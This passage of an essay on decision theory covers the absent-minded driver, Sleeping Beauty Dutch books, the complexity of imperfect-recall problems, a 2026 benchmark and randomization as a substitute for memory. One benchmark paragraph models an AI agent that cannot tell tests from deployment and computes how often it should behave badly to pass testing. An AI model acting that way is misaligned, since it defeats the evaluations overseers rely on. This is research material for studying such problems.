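Philosophers have also compared the pairings by asking which of them a bookmaker could exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. They usually use the Sleeping Beauty problem, from which thirding and halfing get their names. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and she forgets the first waking before the second. When she wakes, a thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3 and a halfer gives it 1/2.

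In the MIT thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Rachael Briggs uses Dutch books and measures of how accurate beliefs are to argue that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists should favour halfing. These two pairings also recover the driver's best plan.

A bet shows what goes wrong for an evidential thirder. At each waking, someone offers her a ticket that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects that if she accepts now, she will accept at every waking, so she would win twice after tails. She calculates an expected gain of (2/3) × $2 − (1/3) × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts. But she loses an average of 50 cents per experiment.

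To make the loss certain, the bookmaker sells her another bet before she goes to sleep. It wins $2.60 on heads and loses $2.40 on tails, so at even odds she expects to gain 10 cents from it. Combined with the tickets, it leaves her 40 cents down either way. A causal thirder would refuse the tickets because she counts only one win after tails, and an evidential halfer would refuse them because she gives tails a probability of only 1/2. A causal halfer would refuse them too, but she falls for Piccione and Rubinstein's $1.10 bet.

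Some Dutch books still work against evidential halfers. Suppose Beauty wakes twice in every experiment, in two rooms of different colours. In half of all experiments, the rooms are white and black. In the other half, one room is grey and the other is equally likely to be white or black. In each white or black room, someone offers her a ticket that wins $1 if the experiment has no grey room and loses $3 if it has one.

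Halfing and thirding now give the same probabilities, because every experiment has two wakings. In a white room, she assigns probability 2/3 to there being no grey room. If she treats a black room as the mirror image of a white one, she expects to make the same choice in both. She then calculates the same gain of 33 cents as before, accepts the bet, and loses an average of 50 cents per experiment. An extra bet at the start again makes the loss certain.

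She can avoid this if she treats her choice as evidence only about situations that look exactly the same. The driver's exits look the same, so this Dutch book does not count against his use of evidential halfing. But it shows that the method depends on which other choices count as the same as this one.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalized version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. It can be combined with Briggs's argument against evidential thirders to argue for halfing, or with Hitchcock's earlier Dutch book against causal halfers to argue against causal decision theory. According to the paper, the problem is that causal decision theory lets the value of outcomes the decider knows to be impossible affect her choice. A driver without a coin who always continues does something similar when he assigns turning off a value of 2,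 although he knows he will not continue at one exit and turn off at the other.

In the blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that Beauty's vulnerability to Dutch books does not show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. On the one-turn view, her wakings are like two colleagues who each make a reasonable bet but together lose money. Someone who thinks she chooses for every waking at once will see less reason to excuse the loss.

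The choice between belief rules also remains open. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, gives heads a probability of 1/2. When she wakes and takes into account that someone has woken her today, the probability falls below 1/2. For example, if in her dream she considers each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday equally likely, waking rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. If Ackermans is right, evidential halfing gives the driver the best plan only by relying on a mistaken belief.

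### How far causal reasoning can follow the plan

The driver's choices at the two exits match because the same person makes both. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines whether causal thirding still agrees with the best plan when the match is imperfect. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. Before she chooses, a predictor who is right 75% of the time puts $1 million in the closed box if he predicts that she will take it alone. Taking only the closed box earns $750,000 on average, and taking both earns $251,000. But causal decision theory ordinarily recommends taking both, since her choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

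In the paper's model, the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the closed box at random. If it lands tails, he runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes it alone. An agent who is a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the copy. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Otherwise it costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box is about $332,667, so she takes one box, as the best plan does. As in the driver's case, this gain equals the difference in expected payoff at the planning stage ($499,000) divided by the average number of choices (1.5).

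The method extends to other people and devices whose behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. It can fail if their behaviour changes abruptly, for instance if a predictor responds quite differently to an action that is certain than to one that is nearly certain. For some problems of this kind, no reasonable rule for belief always reconciles causal decision theory with the best plan. The method also works badly for an agent who cannot randomize.

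### The difficulty of finding the best policy

The driver can compare all his policies because he chooses only one number. In larger problems this comparison is the hard part. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) explain that finding the best policy under imperfect recall is equivalent to maximizing a polynomial whose variables are probabilities. For example, 2x²y − 3xyz becomes a decision problem in which chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the player passes through one information set twice, for x², and another once, for y. Her payoff is zero unless she goes left every time. The nonzero payoffs are 4 and −6, twice the coefficients, because chance picks each term only half the time. The square comes from absent-mindedness, as it does in the driver's 4p − 3p².

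*Imperfect-Recall Games* compares how hard it is to find a best policy and the two kinds of equilibrium for a single player.

| Target | To very high precision | To moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete | Efficient, if each choice has a limited number of options |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Efficient |

The task for the best policy is to decide whether any policy reaches a given payoff. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution, which a search by local improvements will eventually find, though it may take impractically long. Researchers believe that no efficient method exists for the hardest problems in either class. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that a decider who does not look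 for the best policy and accepts moderate precision can solve the remaining problems quickly.

Single-turn equilibria also exist in some games where standard ones do not. In one example from that paper, a footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper will learn to dive that way. If she picks at random each time, she often spoils her own shot and would do better to settle on one side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach to several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of that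 kind.

### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall. They generated 61 problems, some with decision trees of more than 20 million points, and compared eight methods. One was Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. The other seven search for causal equilibria by following the slope of the payoff.

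Three of the seven are forms of gradient descent, which moves the policy a short way in the direction that raises the payoff. The other four are forms of regret matching, which keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero. If the driver starts at p = 0.5, RM+ moves p to 1, then to 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, already close to 2/3.

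The problems come from three families. In the simulation problems, a tester runs an AI agent in situations that it cannot tell from real use, and deploys it only if it behaves well. In one example, the agent earns 1 for behaving well after deployment, 10 for behaving badly, and 0 if the tester catches it. The tester runs at most two tests, each with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability p, it reaches deployment with probability 0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p² and then earns 10 − 9p on average. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43 on average. "Always behave badly" earns 2 and also passes the one-turn test, so the tests could leave a badly coordinated agent behaving worse than a well-coordinated one.

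In the detection problems, an AI system looks for suitable people, such as blood donors, in a network of related candidates. It remembers the suitable people it has found but, for privacy, must forget the others, so it may ask the same unsuitable person again. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. The third family is random decision trees, included as a check against choosing problems that favour one method.

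Each slope-following method ran from 12 random starting policies, usually with a four-hour limit. The gradient methods ran with several settings, including 27 for AMSGrad, which adapts its step size. Regret matching has no settings to adjust.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
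| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a simulation problem with 540,000 points, it had found a policy with a payoff of 6.41 when time ran out, while regret matching reached 8.54 in about 19 seconds. AMSGrad converged most often, but the regret matching methods found the highest payoff more often. Nobody has yet explained why they find such high payoffs.

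In the sample of problems that the paper reports in detail, the single-turn equilibria found by the slope-following methods achieved the best possible payoff every time Gurobi ran long enough to establish it. On a random problem with 42,000 points, however, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before running out of time, while the best policy from the other methods was worth 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which both gradient descent and regret matching end at a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best.

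A decider who gets stuck on a problem with millions of points therefore has an excuse that the driver on Wei Dai's road lacks. No known method could reliably find a better policy for that problem in a reasonable time, whereas the driver only has to compare "always exit" with "always continue".

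## Does needing a coin count against being an agent?

The driver needs a coin to carry out his best plan. This is odd in the usual theory of rational choice, where a coin can break a tie but never improves on the best option. Robert Aumann, who later helped defend the driver's randomized plan, once found it "difficult to accept" that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip (quoted in Icard 2019, *Why Be Random?*).

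### Why an ideal agent can do without chance

Suppose a driver with a perfect memory tosses a biased coin at each exit and continues with probability 2/3. He would do equally well on average if he made both tosses in the bar, memorized the results, and followed them. He would then be choosing one of four plans at random.

| Plan drawn in the bar | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exit at both | 1/9 | 0 |
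| Exit at the first, continue at the second | 2/9 | 0 |
| Continue at the first, exit at the second | 2/9 | 4 |
| Continue at both | 4/9 | 1 |

His average payoff is (2/9) × 4 + (4/9) × 1 = 4/3. An average is never higher than the largest number that goes into it, so at least one of the four plans must do as well as the coins. Continuing and then exiting earns 4, so this driver should follow that plan every time.

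The same argument works for any decider who remembers everything. Kuhn proved that such a decider can replace coin tosses along the way with a single random choice of a complete plan at the start. McGregor and colleagues prove that a mixture of policies has a probability of success equal to the weighted average of the policies' own probabilities. They also show that for any goal and any policy, some deterministic policy is at least as likely to succeed. They construct it by replacing each coin toss with the action most likely to lead to success from that point.

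### One toss in the bar, or a toss at every exit

The absent-minded driver cannot follow either of the two plans that treat the exits differently. If he picks a plan at random in the bar and remembers only which one he picked, he can average at most 1, which he could also get without a coin by always continuing. If he instead tosses a coin at every exit, he can average 4/3.

If the coin favours continuing two to one, the driver turns off at the first exit on a third of his drives, whether he tosses once in the bar or separately at each exit. If he tosses once, he ends up at the motel on all the other drives, so his average payoff is 2/3. If he tosses at each exit, he can still turn off at the second, and he gets home on two ninths of all drives. The second toss lets him act differently at the two exits without knowing which is which. Game theorists call a single draw at the start a mixed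 strategy, and separate draws along the way a behavioural strategy.

The averaging argument is correct about mixtures, but it doesn't apply to the driver, because his policy is not a mixture of other policies he could follow. In a large group where half the drivers use p = 1/3 and the other half always continue, two-thirds continue at the first exit, just as if everyone used p = 2/3. But three-quarters of the drivers who reach the second exit are ones who always continue, so five-sixths continue there. The group behaves differently at the two exits, which no single memoryless driver can do. Both of its policies earn 1, so the group averages 1, while a driver who uses p = 2/3 at both exits earns 4/3 on average.

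Icard's general condition is that randomizing can help only if some blend of two options is worth more than the average of their payoffs. The driver's payoff curve meets this condition because it bends downward.

Ordinary forgetting does not make a coin necessary. Suppose the woman with the spare key puts it under the mat with probability h and looks there with probability k. She finds it with probability hk + (1 − h)(1 − k). With k fixed, this is linear in h, so she can move h to whichever of 0 or 1 is better without lowering her chance of finding the key. She can then do the same with k, so she never needs a coin. The driver's payoff contains p², and Tewolde and colleagues point out that higher powers like this can make randomizing necessary.

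### Policies that are uniquely best for some goal

McGregor and colleagues also ask when a goal has only one best policy, and so determines a system's behaviour completely. They prove that if there are no limits on the available policies, a policy is the only best one for some goal exactly when it never uses chance.

Every policy without chance is uniquely best for something. The proof uses a world designed to test for the policy in question. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success if all its earlier actions were the ones the policy would take. After any other action, it can no longer succeed. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs from it at the third step has a (1/4)³, or 1/64, chance of failing, because it may have had no success by then. Any other policy likewise has some chance of failing.

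This world sends the system random signals, so any situation in which another policy would act differently can come up. It also never guarantees success at any single step, because after a guaranteed success the system could do anything and still have achieved its goal.

The other half of the proof shows that a policy that uses chance is never uniquely best. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at some point to decide whether to continue. It is an even mixture of two policies that differ from it only at that point, where one continues with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. By the averaging argument, one of these does at least as well as the original.

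This second half of the proof does not apply to the driver. Splitting his fair coin at the first exit would require a driver who continues with probability 1/4 there and 1/2 at later exits, and that driver would need a memory. On the road with endless exits, p = 1/2 is therefore uniquely best among memoryless policies, even though it uses chance.

This could not happen if the driver could choose from all the deterministic policies, but he has only two of them, "always exit" and "always continue". He needs the coin because he lacks memory. McGregor and colleagues contrast him with systems that can remember everything but may toss a coin only once. A policy for such a system that uses the toss is still a mixture of other policies, so it is never uniquely best, even if we exclude all the deterministic policies from the comparison.

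They also stress that needing chance has nothing to do with the failure of his attributed beliefs to update.

### Chance as a substitute for memory

Icard argues that there are two good reasons to randomize. One is lack of time or information. A footballer taking a penalty may have no good way to predict the goalkeeper. If picking a side at random looks best when he has to kick, he should do that. This reason disappears if he can work out which way the goalkeeper is likely to dive. The other reason is limited memory, and it applies even to someone who can work out the best policy without effort.

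The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomized method has a better nonrandom alternative that takes more thought. The absent-minded driver is a counterexample, because more thought would not tell him which exit he is at.

Icard's own example is also a driver, who will come to 35 identical stop signs at empty intersections. At each, there is a one in ten chance that a police officer is watching. Running a sign in front of an officer costs her 20, so each sign she runs costs her 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car, more each time, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in total.

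| What she does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always runs the signs | 71.0 |
| Always stops | 28.1 |
| Runs each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Keeps count, stops at 32 and runs 3 | 27.1 |

If she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, tossing a weighted coin is better than either fixed rule. It is slightly worse than counting, because some days she runs too many signs and other days too few.

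Randomness can also help a decision-maker with some memory. In another of Icard's examples, which draws on work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover from around 1970, a machine watches repeated tosses of a coin and has to guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The machine has only two memory states, one for each guess. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess 99% until it sees tails and then guess 90% forever. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time, but after 500 it is right barely more than half the time, because by then even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has almost certainly landed tails at least once.

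The machine does better if it returns to the other guess with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads while guessing 90%. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long it watches. With only two states, it cannot count how many heads it has seen since the last tails. The small chance of returning partly makes up for this, because the machine is more likely to change its guess during a long run of heads than during a short one. In the formal sense this machine is absent-minded too, since it repeatedly returns to the same memory state with no record of how often it has been there.

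Animals may use chance in a similar way. Icard describes a 1993 experiment in which the psychologist Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking a left and a right key in varied sequences. When the birds only had to use both keys equally often, they learned to alternate. When they had to balance all pairs of pecks, they learned to peck left twice and then right twice. Balancing all sequences of three pecks takes a repeating pattern of at least eight, and none of the birds learned one. Almost all of them came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing. Icard grants that the longer pattern is also hard to discover, so limited memory may not be the whole explanation.

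### Memoryless policies in machine learning

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to train systems that cannot see everything relevant about their surroundings. Many standard training methods assumed that the system could see all of this, in which case there is always a best policy that does not randomize. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed searching over randomized policies too when this assumption fails.

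Their main example amounts to a game with two buttons. At any moment, one button is right and the other is wrong. Pressing the right one wins a dollar and makes the other button the right one. Pressing the wrong one loses a dollar, and the right button stays the same. The player cannot see which button is right and remembers nothing.

If she always presses the same button, she wins at most once and then loses a dollar every time. If she presses the left button with probability p, her long-run average is −(2p − 1)² dollars per press, so a fair coin is best and lets her break even. If she could remember her last press, she could alternate and win every time after at most one loss. Singh and colleagues point out that raising the stakes can make the gap between the coin and any fixed choice, and the gap between memory and the coin, as large as one likes.

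In some applications, engineers deliberately avoid the coin. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, study controllers that are decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions about a situation and then act. People can read such a tree and check what it will do, which matters in fields like medicine, but a tree that tosses coins is harder to interpret. In the training method they study, the controller can use only the answers it has received so far, and it loses them after each action.

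Kohler and colleagues show that training such a tree by trial and error amounts to training a policy that has no memory and makes no random choices in a world it can only partly observe. They tried the training methods on very simple tasks for which they already knew the best tree. The methods consistently failed to find it, although they succeeded on tasks where nothing was hidden.

### A limited agent, or no agent?

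Whether the driver needs a coin depends on the payoffs as well as on him. If the motel is worth m instead of 1, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + mp², where p is his probability of continuing at each exit. For m up to 2, the best p is 2/(4 − m), which rises from 2/3 when m is 1 to 1 when m is 2. When m is 2 or more, he should always continue, so he doesn't need the coin. Raising m doesn't change his memory or his reasoning, so it would be strange if it made him an agent.

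With a memory, the driver would also have no need for a coin, whatever the road. It therefore makes sense to treat his need for a coin as a sign of what he cannot remember. Icard concludes that the only way to improve some agents who randomize is to give them more memory.

Needing a coin does not always show that an agent is limited. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors learns your policy before choosing, you should randomize however good your memory is. Icard sets such cases aside because the policy itself affects what the opponent does. The driver's policy affects where he ends up only through the turns he takes.

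One might object that a person who lets a coin decide gives up some authority over what she does. Icard acknowledges this concern and leaves it open. On any particular drive, the driver has no reason to turn off at this exit rather than continue. But he has a reason for how he weights his coin, and he would change the weighting if he heard that the motel had improved. Someone who thinks this is not enough for agency would also have to say that Machado's pigeons stopped acting to get food when the pattern became too long for them, although they were still pecking the same keys for the same reward.

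### Can behaviour alone show that something is an agent?

If needing a coin does not rule out agency, an observer might look for some other sign of it in what a system does. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, proposes using Bayesian statistics to do this. McGregor and colleagues describe the proposal as starting with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, then providing algorithms for judging which class a system belongs to and, if it is an agent, what its goal is.

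McGregor and colleagues think their theorem about uniquely best policies raises a difficulty for any method of identifying agents by their behaviour. Every system that never uses chance is uniquely best for some goal, including a doorstop, which always does the same thing. So if being optimal for some goal makes something an agent, we can't rule out a doorstop by watching its behaviour.

Considering only memoryless systems doesn't help, because each value of p is uniquely best on some road. Suppose a factory fault produces a car that continues with probability 0.9. Its policy is the best memoryless one if the motel is worth 16/9, or about 1.78. Any p of at least 1/2 is uniquely best when the motel is worth 4 − 2/p, and smaller values are uniquely best on roads where continuing and turning off swap roles.

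A supporter of behavioural tests could answer that we should give little weight to contrived goals. McGregor and colleagues agree that it will rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. They suspect that studying limited agents, which they have only begun to do, is the way to pick out better attributions. Their theorem is compatible with a test that ranks goals by plausibility, but the ranking must come from something other than the system's behaviour.

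Preferring simple goals would not be enough to identify the faulty car, because a road with a motel worth 16/9 is hardly more contrived than one with a motel worth 1.
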